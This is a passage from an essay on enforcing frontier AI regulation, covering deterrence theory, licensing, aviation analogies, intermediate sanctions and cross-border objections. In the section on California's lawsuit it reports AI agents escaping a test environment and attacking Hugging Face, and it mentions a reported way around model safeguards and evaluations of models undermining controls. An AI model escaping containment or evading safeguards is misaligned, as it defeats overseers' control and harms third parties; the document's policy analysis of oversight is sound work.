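In Becker's formula, doubling the fine has the same effect as doubling the chance of paying it. Since inspectors cost money and a larger fine costs the state almost nothing, Becker reasoned that a government could save money by catching fewer offenders and fining them more. But Curl and Rozenshtein, citing a review by the criminologist Daniel Nagin, say that certainty of punishment deters crime far more than severity does, and that governments may therefore gain more from monitoring AI developers than from raising the maximum penalty. Most of the research behind that advice concerns individuals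 and ordinary crime, though, and a company with a legal department may weigh the risks more carefully than an individual offender.

### The deterrence trap

John Coffee, an American legal scholar, pointed out in *No Soul to Damn* (1981) that a company cannot pay more than it has. He imagined a company worth $10 million that could gain $1 million from a crime. If its chance of being caught is below 10%, the fine needed to deter it is more than $10 million, which the company could not pay. Coffee called this the deterrence trap. In Becker's terms, this happens when the gain divided by the chance of being caught (g/p) is larger than the company's wealth.

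A young laboratory could easily be unable to pay a fine large enough to deter it. With the same €120 million gain and the same 10% chance of a fine, deterrence would take €1.2 billion, which a laboratory with €800 million in the bank does not have. Under the AI Act, fines become too small to deter much sooner, because they are capped at €15 million for laboratories with few sales. Coffee also worried that a fine that cripples a company hurts employees, creditors and customers who had no part in the offence, so courts hesitate to impose it.

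The regulator can escape the trap by making detection more likely. If the chance of a fine rose from 10% to 60%, any fine above €200 million would deter the breach. The regulator can also remove the gain by keeping the model off the market until the developer has done the tests.

### Why firms often comply anyway

Becker's condition predicts more lawbreaking than regulators usually find. The environmental economist Winston Harrington pointed this out in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted* (1988). In American pollution control around 1980, inspectors rarely visited firms, seldom punished the violators they caught, and imposed small fines when they did. Yet most firms seemed to comply most of the time, a result now known as the Harrington paradox.

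Harrington argued that a regulator can get more compliance from a small fine by treating firms according to their records. The regulator keeps a lenient list and a strict list. It rarely inspects firms on the lenient list and does not fine them for a first breach, but it moves any violator it catches to the strict list, where it inspects often and fines breaches. A firm returns to the lenient list only when an inspector finds it in compliance.

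Suppose complying costs a firm €10 million a year. On the strict list it faces a 50% chance of inspection and a €15 million fine, so the expected fine is €7.5 million and, by Becker's condition, the firm will evade. But a firm that always evades stays on the strict list forever, at a total discounted cost of €37.5 million. If the lenient list carries a 10% yearly chance of inspection, complying until an inspector lets the firm return to that list costs about €20.6 million, including the cost of any later spells on the strict list. The firm therefore complies, although the fine alone would not be enough to make it.

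In the same example, once the firm is back on the lenient list, it does best by evading again until someone catches it. On these figures it would spend about one year in six on the strict list and obey only in those years. That may be tolerable for a pollutant that does its damage gradually, but it would be a poor way to regulate AI developers' tests for biological weapons.

Firms may also comply for reasons outside the model, such as pride or concern for their reputation. The paradox may also be smaller than it looks. In a 2006 article on Norwegian firms, Karine Nyborg and Kjetil Telle asked whether there was a paradox. Minor violations were common in Norway and brought light penalties, while serious ones were rare and could bring severe penalties, which is roughly what Becker would have predicted. An AI regulator can expect many developers to obey without the threat of a ruinous fine, but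 it has little reason to expect this of a developer that has already refused.

### Making the developer earn entry

Under a licensing system, a developer may not sell a model until the regulator approves it, so the regulator does not need to threaten exclusion. In the example above, a developer that withheld its test results would be certain to lose €40 million for every month it held out. It could still earn money from its older models, which limits the pressure.

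Licensing also makes one kind of breach much easier to detect, because anyone can see that an unlicensed model is on sale. Curl and Rozenshtein note that a regulator can easily check whether a company submitted a model for review, but struggles to check whether the company's internal safety practices match its public promises.

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), the fullest early proposal, described two licences. A deployment licence would work like the approval of a medicine. The developer would have to show that the model met safety standards, and would keep the licence only while the model continued to meet them. A development licence would apply before training, because thieves can steal a model before its release, and staff and outside testers may use it long before the public does. To get one, a developer might have to secure the model's weights against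 theft, keep a register of incidents and assess the risks before each new training run.

Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only for the most dangerous activities, and only where other approaches looked inadequate. They said it might overburden developers of the models that existed in 2023. Several of them worked for OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, which gave critics a reason for suspicion, although they also warned that regulation can strengthen established firms.

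### What became of the licensing proposals

Licensing had prominent supporters in 2023 and 2024. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate hearing in May 2023 that a new agency should license the most capable models. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed an independent licensing body that September. In April 2024 four other senators, led by Mitt Romney, suggested licences based only on biological, chemical, nuclear and cyber risks. Congress enacted none of these proposals.

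By September 2025 Hawley and Blumenthal were asking for less. Their bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), would bar a developer from deploying an advanced system unless it joined a federal testing programme and handed over what the government asked for, including the weights. Refusal would cost at least $1 million a day, with no upper limit. The bill does not require a model to pass the tests, so a developer that cooperated fully could still release a model with alarming results. It leaves licensing to a later recommendation to Congress. Solender reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (2026) that the two senators pressed for a vote in September 2026, after AI agents had hacked public websites, but that the Speaker of the House signalled no action before the November elections.

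President Trump's executive order of June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), sets up a voluntary scheme for developers to give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before wider release. The order states that nothing in the scheme authorises mandatory licensing.

Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a different kind of licence requirement. According to Mills (2026), in *US AI Security Laws Take Center Stage in 2026*, it told Anthropic to obtain an export licence before giving any foreigner, including its own foreign staff in the United States, access to its Mythos and Fable models. Someone had reported a way around the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not separate out foreign users at short notice, so it switched off both models worldwide. The department lifted the requirement after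 18 days. The order also cut off American customers, which shows how hard it can be to target an exclusion precisely. Because Anthropic complied, the case shows that exclusion can work within days against a cooperative developer, but it is much weaker evidence about one that resists.

Licensing has since returned to Congress. In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) counted three serious bills in early December that would let the government block dangerous models. One, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before release. The Ban Superintelligence Act would go further and require a permit for any work on advanced AI, with 20-year prison sentences for the worst offenders (Wilkins, 2026, *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*).

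A licence requires the developer to show that its model is safe enough, but a draft bill circulated by Anthropic would put the burden of proof on the government. According to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026), a judge could stop a model only if it posed an imminent threat of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or severe injury to more than 50 people. The government would find this very difficult to prove if the developer was withholding its test results.

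Senate leaders discussed a middle course that would let the federal government block unsafe models and let companies challenge those decisions in federal court (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). The talks had stalled by the end of September (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, points out that any strict bill would also have to survive a presidential veto. The states that have acted chose lighter duties. According to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the laws of California, New York and Illinois focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. The EU's AI Act does not require approval before release either.

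### How aviation does it

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves the design of an aircraft, the factory that builds it and each aircraft the factory produces. It can reinspect any of them and suspend or revoke the certificate. The holder can appeal to a separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, and an appeal normally puts the suspension on hold. If the FAA declares an emergency, the suspension takes effect at once, but the board must then decide the appeal within 60 days. An AI law could copy this combination of an immediate order and a fast appeal.

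The FAA can also ground a whole model of aircraft. Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people, and the FAA grounded the model on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash. It let the aircraft fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed the flight-control software and the FAA approved new pilot training. In January 2020 Boeing estimated that the grounding would cost it more than $18 billion. A year later it accepted a criminal penalty of about $244 million. The suspension was by far the heavier sanction, and there were clear conditions for lifting it, so Boeing had a strong reason to fix the fault.

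The same case shows how a licence can fail. The FAA approved the 737 MAX in 2017 after letting Boeing's employees do much of the checking on its behalf. A congressional investigation later found that Boeing had withheld crucial information about the software involved in both crashes. An AI developer that would hide test results from an investigator might also hide them from a licensing office, which could then license a dangerous product and falsely reassure the public.

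Speed is another difficulty. Certifying a new type of aircraft commonly takes five years or more, whereas developers replace their leading AI models within months. An AI licence that required close to that much checking would stop most releases.

### What strictness costs

Becker's formula can justify penalties that are too high as well as too low. A developer that could be ruined for misreading a vague duty may hold back a useful model or spend far more on lawyers than the breach could have cost the public. Anderljung and colleagues feared that heavy regulation could even slow AI safety research. Very high penalties for small breaches also remove the reason to avoid large ones, since a developer that already faces the maximum for a late document loses nothing more by hiding a dangerous test result. Regulators should therefore reserve severe early sanctions for conduct that no careful company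 would commit by accident, such as releasing a model without the required tests or falsifying their results.

Harsh sanctions may also discourage companies from reporting their own incidents. In the earlier example, a developer that stays silent about a breach faces an expected fine of €30 million. It will stay silent if reporting brings the full €300 million fine, but it does better by reporting if the regulator promises to fine anyone who reports first less than €30 million. A heavier fine for concealment then makes reporting more attractive.

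American aviation has used a version of this bargain since the 1970s. Pilots send confidential reports of mistakes to NASA, and the FAA waives the penalty for an accidental violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations. Such a scheme would be harder to run for AI. There are only a handful of leading developers, so the regulator could often guess which one sent a report, and a written promise not to punish honest reports would therefore matter more than anonymity.

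Eugene Bardach and Robert Kagan made a broader case against strict enforcement in *Going by the Book* (1982), a study of American inspectors. They called a rule unreasonable in a particular case if complying would cost much more than it achieved. Inspectors who enforced such rules to the letter provoked the resentment that Ayres and Braithwaite later warned of, so managers shared less information with them. Bardach and Kagan blamed laws that were written for the worst firms but applied to all firms alike. An AI regulator that oversees only a few large developers has a better chance of avoiding this problem, but a licence that required identical paperwork from all of them would repeat it.

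A licence would burden small developers most. An application that cost €5 million would take 0.05% of turnover for a company with €10 billion in sales, and 25% for one with €20 million. Anderljung and colleagues suggested subsidies. Lawmakers can also exempt smaller models, as the Hawley–Blumenthal bill does by covering only systems trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. But as training methods improve, models below a fixed threshold may become dangerous, so the exemption would need regular review.

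Regulators may also lack the knowledge to approve a model. In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) accept that regulators have limited expertise and access to information, but argue that they are better placed to judge a company's safety practices than to write detailed rules. A licensing office could apply this by asking the developer to explain how it tested the model, having outside experts repeat a sample of the tests, and refusing a licence if the results did not match. The office would still need staff who could tell a good test from a bad one, and would have to compete for them with the developers it licenses.

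## The case for adding sanctions between fines and exclusion

A regulator that can choose only between a small fine and a ban often ends up using neither. Suppose a developer can afford the fine for withholding the safety tests of a model that millions of people use at work. A court might well strike down an order to withdraw the model as disproportionate, because it would disrupt all those users over a missing document. So the regulator sends another letter instead of imposing either penalty. On this view, the main fault in AI enforcement is the shortage of sanctions heavier than an ordinary fine and lighter than market exclusion.

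Intermediate sanctions should also make exclusion easier to use. A court reviewing a ban will ask whether a milder sanction would have worked, and a regulator that has already tried one can answer from experience.

To be useful, a sanction between fines and exclusion has to take more from the developer than the developer gains by refusing to comply, and it has to end when the developer complies. It should also do little harm to anyone else, which is harder to arrange.

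### Penalties that grow by the day

A regulator can use a periodic penalty to keep charging a developer that has already reached the cap on a fine. In the earlier example, a developer with a turnover of €10 billion earned roughly €1.32 million a day by selling an untested model. The EU's maximum periodic penalty for that developer, €1.37 million a day, would just cancel those earnings. The developer would gain nothing by refusing to comply, but it would have little reason to comply quickly.

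The AI Act has no working daily penalty for general-purpose models, where a dispute over safety tests is most likely to arise. A daily penalty would fall on the company and its shareholders, and customers would hardly notice. It works badly against a young laboratory, because a company with annual sales of €20 million would pay only about €2,740 a day at 5% of daily turnover. Lawmakers could add a fixed minimum, as Hawley and Blumenthal did in their bill.

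A larger developer could try to stop the payments by handing over some of the documents and arguing that the breach has ended. The regulator can make this harder by listing at the start exactly what it must receive before they end.

### Suspending a feature or a version

A regulator can also suspend only the part of a product that breaches the rules. If a developer releases a new version without the required tests, the regulator could order it to take down that version but let it keep the previous one running. The developer would lose what it gained from the breach, and its customers would go back to the model they had before. Article 93 of the AI Act probably allows this, since the Commission may restrict a model as well as withdraw it.

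The Grok case suggests that a company can remove a single feature within days. Ofcom contacted X about the sexualised images on 5 January 2026, gave it four days to explain itself, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. By 15 January, X said it had stopped the Grok account from making intimate images of people. Ofcom kept investigating. It had not ordered the change, so the case is better evidence of what is technically possible than of how a resisting developer would react to an order.

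A developer could evade an order by releasing the same ability under another name or through another app, so the order should cover any product that runs on the same weights or has the same dangerous ability. Even a well-drafted order would not stop the developer from using the model inside the company.

### How British business disruption measures work

When a company abroad ignores a regulator, the regulator may find it easier to act against the businesses the company depends on. The *Online Safety Act 2023* lets Ofcom ask a court for a service restriction order, which makes other firms, such as payment firms, advertising networks, search engines and platforms that carry its content, stop helping a non-compliant service to run or earn money. Ofcom can also seek an access restriction order against the firms through which people reach the service, such as internet providers and app stores.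 Blocking access excludes the service from the market, so only the service restriction order falls between fines and exclusion. Ofcom can seek an interim version of either order.

| Order | What Ofcom must show about the breach | What it must show about harm | Who must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Service restriction | It has happened and is continuing | The order is appropriate for preventing harm to people in the UK, and proportionate to the risk | Payment firms, advertising networks, search engines, other platforms |
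| Interim service restriction | It is likely | The risk is too serious to wait for proof | The same firms |
| Access restriction | It has happened and is continuing | A service restriction order has failed, or would probably fail, to prevent significant harm | Internet providers, app stores |
| Interim access restriction | It is likely | The risk is too serious to wait, and a service restriction order has failed or would probably fail | The same firms |

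For a full service restriction order, Ofcom must show a continuing breach and one of four further things: the provider has disobeyed a formal decision telling it what to do; it has not paid a penalty for the breach, where the decision imposed only a penalty; it would probably disobey such a decision; or the circumstances or the risk of harm justify going to court before the usual steps are complete. A separate route applies to providers that ignore a notice about terrorism or child abuse material.

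The judge then has to weigh the rights of the provider, of the firms that would carry out the order, and of British users. The order must name those firms, specify what they must do and by when, and have an end date. It can require them to break existing contracts. As far as possible, it must affect only people in the UK.

For an interim order, the *Online Safety Act 2023* also requires the judge to find prima facie grounds for thinking that Ofcom would obtain the full order. The interim order lapses on its end date or when the judge decides on the full order, whichever comes first.

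A payment order would hurt a developer that sells chatbot subscriptions by card more than one that invoices large companies, because those companies can pay by bank transfer to another country. A developer could also look for a payment firm that the order does not name. The Act's duties concern online content, so it would not help with a dispute over a model's safety tests. Parliament would have to write similar powers into an AI law.

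Ofcom has been cautious even with these measures. In January it called them a significant intervention because of their effect on the services and information available in Britain. It also warned of a "high bar" for court action over Grok, according to MLex's *Grok ban remains on table, but UK regulator warns of ‘high bar’*. The law firm Linklaters notes that Ofcom had threatened the message board 4chan with disruption orders before it began preparing an application against a suicide forum in May 2026. If a regulator treats an intermediate sanction as a last resort, it still lacks a practical step between fines and exclusion.

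### The suicide forum and Ofcom's requests to Parliament

The forum, which campaigners have linked to more than 130 deaths in the UK, was the first service Ofcom investigated under the Act. It had tried to block British visitors, but registered users could still log in. In May 2026 Ofcom fined the provider £950,000, told it to comply and warned that it was preparing to go to court. The forum closed the gap in its block but did not pay the fine. This suggests that the threat of a court order had some effect, although Ofcom issued its formal decision and the fine at the same time.

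Once the block worked, Ofcom could no longer show a continuing breach, so it could not go to court. Ofcom (2026) explained in July that it had considered asking for an order that would take effect automatically if the forum let British users back in, but the Act provides no way to make one, so Ofcom could only keep checking that the block still worked.

Ofcom suggested five changes in *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter of 6 October to a House of Lords committee. Most of them would also matter in a law on AI models.

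Ofcom would like to be able to seek an order even after a breach has ended, so that a court could act against a service that has complied or left but could easily return. An AI developer could exploit the present rule by refusing to hand over its test results for a year, producing them the day before the hearing, and doing the same with its next model. A conditional order would stop this. It should apply only after a serious breach, and it should expire after a fixed time so that a developer that has reformed does not stay under threat indefinitely.

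Ofcom also asked for orders based on an unpaid fine alone. At present, a provider can ignore the fine once it has fixed the breach, and most of the providers Ofcom has fined have not paid. The change would help most against foreign companies with no British assets to seize. It would matter less against the largest AI developers, which usually have offices and bank accounts in the countries that regulate them.

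The third request is for a lower threshold for interim orders. Griffiths says that, in practice, showing a breach is likely takes about as much evidence as proving it for a full order, which defeats the purpose of an interim order. Ofcom would prefer to have to show only grounds to suspect a breach, urgency, and a risk of serious harm to the public interest. The case for this is stronger in AI than in online safety, because anyone can visit a website and see what is on it, whereas a developer that hides its test results leaves the regulator with little more than suspicion. The regulator could cut off a lawful business on a mistaken suspicion, but a law could reduce that risk by requiring a full hearing within weeks, much as American aviation law gives the appeal board 60 days to review an emergency suspension.

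Ofcom also wants the law to make clear that an order can extend to mirror sites (copies of a blocked site at a new address) without another court application. For AI, an order could similarly cover renamed versions of a model, but it could do little about a model whose weights the developer had already published.

Even with these changes, a court would have to approve each order, which Griffiths concedes is not a quick process. The letter therefore raises a fifth possibility, letting Ofcom itself order a provider to act in urgent cases, with limits and safeguards. The European Commission gave itself a similar power over AI models in its 2026 implementing regulation.

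Smith (2026), in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, warns against giving Ofcom a "litigation-proof cudgel". Companies should be able to predict what the law requires of them, and the regulator's powers also affect users' freedom of expression. Smith adds that the Act covers far more than the large social media companies. The government estimated that it would apply to 25,000 British providers, 80% of them with fewer than ten employees, so a power designed for X would also apply to hobby forums. An AI law limited to the few companies that build the most advanced models would largely avoid this problem. It would still have to define the duties precisely, because a developer cannot obey an urgent order to make its model "safer" without knowing what that requires.

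### Cutting off rented computing power

Many developers train and run their models on computers rented from cloud companies. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes using these companies as enforcers. A regulator could tell a cloud company to limit or end a developer's access until the developer complied. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) points out that a provider can shut off access at any time, while a government cannot take back a chip that someone has bought. The provider can also restore access, so the sanction can end as soon as the developer complies.

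A regulator could use a compute provider to stop a developer from training its next model without cutting off the customers of its current one. This might hurt a company more than any fine now available if its position depends on having a better model every few months. Heim and colleagues think a provider could probably distinguish a large training run from the ordinary running of a finished model, and measure how much computing each one used. The regulator would still have to decide when to impose the sanction, because the provider could not normally see which safety tests the developer had run.

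Governments have done little of this so far. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI began a scheme to make American cloud companies identify their foreign customers, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. British law may go further than its drafters said. The Online Safety Act lets a court restrict any business that helps a service to operate, even indirectly. Open Rights Group's *Access denied*, written while the Act was still a bill, took this to include hosting companies such as Amazon Web Services. On that reading, a court could order a cloud company to stop hosting a chatbot that fell under the Act. The court would have to limit the effect to British users as far as possible, which is difficult when the same data centre serves other countries.

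The largest developers could most easily evade a computing cutoff because they own data centres. Heim and colleagues say that the rules should cover computing that a company provides to itself, but a company such as Google, if it were already defying the regulator, could also refuse an order to cut off its own computing. Other developers could move to a country with weaker rules, and Heim and colleagues accept that their scheme needs several governments to adopt it. A developer could also divide its work among several providers so that none of them saw the whole, unless the providers shared information.

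Compute providers would also have conflicts of interest as enforcers. Microsoft, Google and Amazon rent computers to AI companies, invest in some of them and sell models of their own. An order to cut off a customer could cost a provider money on its investment or weaken one of its rivals. The regulator, not the provider, would therefore have to decide when access stops and resumes.

### Losing public contracts

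A government can refuse to buy from a developer that breaks the law. American agencies can bar a contractor from federal work, usually for up to three years. EU procurement rules let a public body exclude a bidder for grave professional misconduct, but the bidder can return if it shows that it has fixed the problem. Because these exclusions can end, they avoid Scholz's objection to permanent blacklists.

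If public bodies in the EU accounted for 4% of sales at the developer with a turnover of €10 billion, losing them would cost it €400 million in revenue a year. The lost profit would be smaller but would recur every year. A developer with few public customers would lose little.

The ban would also hurt public bodies, since a hospital or tax office might have built its software around the excluded model. Limiting the ban to new contracts would give them time to switch. The developer could most easily evade the ban by selling through a consultancy or a cloud company's catalogue, so it has to cover the model as well as the seller. In the EU, the AI Office could not order such a ban itself, because each public body decides whom to exclude.

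### Deleting a model built on unlawful data

When a company trains a model on data it had no right to use, a fine may leave it with a profitable model. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has responded by making companies delete the models as well as the data. In 2021 it ordered this for Everalbum, a photo app that had used its customers' pictures to develop facial recognition. In 2022 it required the same of WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, over an app that had collected children's data without their parents' consent. In a 2024 joint opinion, European data protection authorities said they may also order a company to erase a model.

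These cases ended in settlements with companies whose models had cost little by the standards of frontier AI. Deleting a leading model could destroy a billion-dollar investment and disable every product built on it, so for the largest developers deletion belongs near the top of the ladder of sanctions. It also suits only breaches like stealing training data, where the company should not keep what it made from the data. If a company hid its safety tests, the model itself may be lawful, and deleting it would not give regulators the tests.

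A developer can get around an order to delete a model if it has already used the model's output to train a successor or published the weights. The order would have to cover models derived from the first one, and the regulator would need access to the developer's training records to find them.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, is trying to change OpenAI's conduct through an injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, for about two and a half days. Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November, alleges that OpenAI lacked proper oversight when it tested models it knew to be dangerous, and that it learned of the attack only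 when Hugging Face told it.

Bonta sued under unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which are older and broader than SB 53, instead of relying on SB 53's modest penalties. According to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), he wants court orders to stop the unlawful practices and remove the danger, $2,500 for each violation by each of the two defendants, repayment of money wrongly obtained, and any profits from the violations.

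The penalties could be trivial or enormous. OpenAI acknowledged to investigators more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during tests. If the court counted each of them as one violation by both defendants, the sum would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000

If a court counted each Californian who relied on a misleading safety promise as a separate violation, the penalty could reach billions of dollars. An injunction is likely to matter more whatever the penalty, because it could dictate how OpenAI tests its models. If a company disobeys an injunction, a judge can hold it in contempt and fine it for each day it fails to comply.

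Bonta also accuses OpenAI of withholding information. He says it answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents. Its public disclosures covered only 27 of them. OpenAI replies that it has dealt constructively with his office and published detailed reports, and that he has singled it out over a problem every major laboratory has found (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The court has not yet decided who is right. If Bonta is right, OpenAI was a resisting developer, and the suit gives him a stronger way to get the documents, since a judge can order a party to disclose evidence and punish a refusal.

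An injunction aimed at testing would do little harm to customers, because ChatGPT could keep running. But the developer can contest it for years, or settle for a promise too vague to enforce. At least eight other states are already suing OpenAI over harm to users of its chatbot, so several courts could give it different instructions. Judges also know little about containing AI agents, so a court that ordered better safeguards would need someone to tell it whether OpenAI had built them.

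### An outside monitor inside the company

Courts and prosecutors sometimes solve that problem by appointing a monitor, an independent expert who works inside the company, checks whether it is obeying and reports back. After an American judge found in 2013 that Apple had conspired to raise the price of e-books, she appointed a lawyer to monitor its compliance with competition law. Apple objected to his fees and his requests to interview executives, and tried to have him removed, but lost on appeal. The case showed that a court can impose a monitor on an unwilling technology company, but that the company can make the monitor's work slow and unpleasant.

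A monitor suits a developer that withholds information because it addresses the refusal directly. The company bears most of the cost, and its customers lose nothing. In Britain, Ofcom can already impose a milder version by requiring a company to pay for a report by an outside expert. The European Commission can appoint experts to evaluate a model, but the AI Act does not provide for a monitor who stays inside the developer for months.

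Two leading developers have recently given outside evaluators access voluntarily. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models, would have employee-like access and would publish its conclusions. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations to work inside the company: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

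OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months, with defined limits on access, to find out whether models try to undermine the controls placed on them. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review by Transluce staff of how well OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception. Sam Altman had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, agreed that the pilot fell short of the promise but welcomed it because OpenAI had acted voluntarily.

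These placements show that outsiders can work inside a frontier laboratory, but also that a company can withhold important evidence when it sets the terms. METR freely published its main conclusions in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted details could help its competitors, which may justify withholding them from the public but does not justify withholding them from a regulator.

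A compulsory monitor would therefore need stronger terms than METR or Apollo Research has. The regulator should choose the monitor, define its work and receive the full report, even if the public sees a shorter one. The company should pay. Apollo Research negotiated a right to explain publicly the limits on its work, and that right is worth copying because it lets outsiders judge how far to trust a reassuring report. The monitor should leave once the company has met stated conditions.

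A company could still keep bad news out of writing or coach its staff before interviews. It could also win the monitor over, especially if the monitor hoped to be hired by the industry later. Banning monitors from working for any developer for a year or two afterwards would help, but few people have the necessary skills, and some of them would turn the job down because of the ban.

### Making named managers liable

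An executive may care more about a personal penalty than about a much larger one that the shareholders pay. Since 2016, British banks have had to say which senior manager is responsible for what, and financial regulators can fine a manager who failed to take reasonable steps. A regulator fined the former chief information officer of the bank TSB £81,620 in 2023, after a botched computer upgrade locked customers out of their accounts. The bank's own fines came to £48.65 million.

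Under the AI Act, fines fall on providers, not their managers. The Online Safety Act creates criminal offences for some failures, but they are hard to use as a step up from fines. SCL's *Ofcom provisionally finds suicide forum in breach of Online Safety Act* explains that nobody can prosecute once Ofcom has imposed a fine or a court has granted a disruption order. Ofcom therefore cannot prosecute after a fine fails, and has to choose between the two at the outset, when it knows least about the company.

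For AI developers, a narrow duty would work best. The law could require one executive to certify that the company had given the regulator every safety test it asked for, and fine that executive personally for knowingly signing a false certificate. The company might try to name a junior safety officer who had no power over releases, or an executive who never visited the country, so the law should specify the role, such as the chief executive or whoever approves the release. It should also forbid the company to reimburse the fine. Making safety staff liable instead might deter good people from taking those jobs.

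Personal penalties do not directly harm customers, but they can turn a dispute over documents into a feud between an official and an executive.

### Objections

Orders to payment firms, advertisers and cloud companies put the work of enforcement on businesses that have done nothing wrong. These businesses have to identify the right customer, break contracts and lose income, and they may be sued if they cut off too much. British law partly addresses this by requiring the judge to consider their rights. A regulator could also repay their reasonable costs and protect them from being sued for obeying. It would be fairer still to first use sanctions that fall on the developer alone, such as daily penalties or a monitor.

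Customers are harder to protect from a suspension. A company that has built its products on a model could lose its business because the developer quarrelled with a regulator, and the more widely a model is used, the more harm its suspension does. The developer may count on this and tell its customers to complain to the government. Stopping new sales first and giving existing customers a few months' notice would weaken their complaints. But notice makes sense only when the danger is not immediate. If a model is helping people attack hospitals, the regulator has to suspend it without notice and accept the disruption.

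Each additional sanction also gives the developer another decision to challenge. Technology companies already litigate the mildest ones. Meta, X and TikTok went to the High Court to resist Ofcom's requests for information, and Administrative Court Blog's *Information notices under the Online Safety Act* (2026) identified nine legal issues in the case. The companies lost, in part because they could not show that the requests were too burdensome, according to Law360's *Meta, X, TikTok Lose Fight Over Ofcom Data Demands*. Meta has separately argued that Ofcom gave itself the power to impose fines of unprecedented size, according to Law360's *Meta Challenges Ofcom's Worldwide Revenue Fine Formula*. If a developer fought four sanctions for nine months each, and the regulator waited for every ruling, it would take three years to reach the fifth.

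The regulator can choose the sanction that fits the refusal instead of working through every sanction in order. A developer that hides its tests could get a monitor and a daily penalty, while one that sells an untested version could be ordered to take it down. The law can also keep the sanction in force during an appeal and refund any penalties if the developer wins. That would be hard on a developer with a good case, since a refund would not make up for months of lost sales. Keeping a sanction in force during an appeal is easier to justify for a daily penalty or a monitor than for an order that stops the company from doing business.

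## The case against escalating across borders

Every sanction described so far depends on a regulator having the right to use it against a company in another country. Many American companies and politicians deny that regulators have this right, and most leading AI developers are American. If the critics are right, a regulator that responds to a refusal with a heavier sanction makes the original wrong worse.

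### What the critics object to

Opponents of cross-border escalation argue that a company that stays in its own country and obeys the law there should not have to answer to a foreign government. A website does nothing special to reach a foreign visitor, who types in an address and gets the same pages as everyone else. If every visitor's home country could regulate the site, its owners would have to obey all of those countries' laws, which in practice means following the strictest, without a vote in any of them. X made a similar argument in Australia, saying that the crackdown on under-age social media accounts undermined international law, according to iTnews' *Musk's X says Australia social media ban crackdown undermines international law*.

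Blocking a service also hurts people who did nothing wrong. Blocking a forum over its pornography also blocks its lawful discussions, and banning a general-purpose AI model over missing documents takes it away from translators, programmers and students. The effects can spread abroad. R Street Institute's *How the GRANITE Act Fights Foreign Censorship of Americans* (2026) points out that platforms usually use the same terms worldwide, so a rule made in Brussels can determine what Americans may post.

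The trade objection is that heavy sanctions work like a tariff on foreign companies. ITIF, a Washington think tank, complains in *The GRANITE Act Can Reshape the Fight Against Foreign Censorship* (2026) that American companies have to "comply, pay, or limit market operations". Critics also object to fines based on worldwide turnover, which they see as charging a company for business it did lawfully elsewhere. If a developer with a worldwide turnover of €10 billion makes €2 billion of its sales in the EU, its maximum fine under the AI Act is €300 million, or 15% of its European sales.

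Many critics add that a company owes a country's regulator nothing more once it blocks visitors from that country, because the regulator then has nobody left there to protect.

### 4chan's refusal

4chan, an anonymous American message board, has resisted Ofcom on these grounds since 2025. British law covers it because the Online Safety Act has no "country of origin" rule, under which a service would answer only to its home regulator (Taylor Wessing, 2025). Ofcom decided that the Act applied because 4chan claimed more than 20 million visitors a month, over 7% of them British (about 1.4 million), and used that share to attract advertisers. These facts come from the American court's opinion, quoted in Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026).

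On 14 April 2025 Ofcom demanded 4chan's written assessment of the risk that illegal content would appear on the site, and asked for the company's worldwide revenue. 4chan provided neither. In October Ofcom fined the company £20,000 and added £100 a day until the daily penalties totalled £6,000.

The larger fines, totalling £520,000, came on 19 March 2026. Ofcom's *4chan fined £450,000 for not protecting children from online pornography* (2026) lists £450,000 for having no age checks, £50,000 for not assessing the risk of illegal material, and £20,000 for terms of service that did not explain how the site protects people from criminal content. Ofcom also threatened daily penalties of £500, £200 and £100 for up to 60 days, a maximum of £48,000 (Wilkins, *Ofcom fines online discussion platform 4chan*, 2026).

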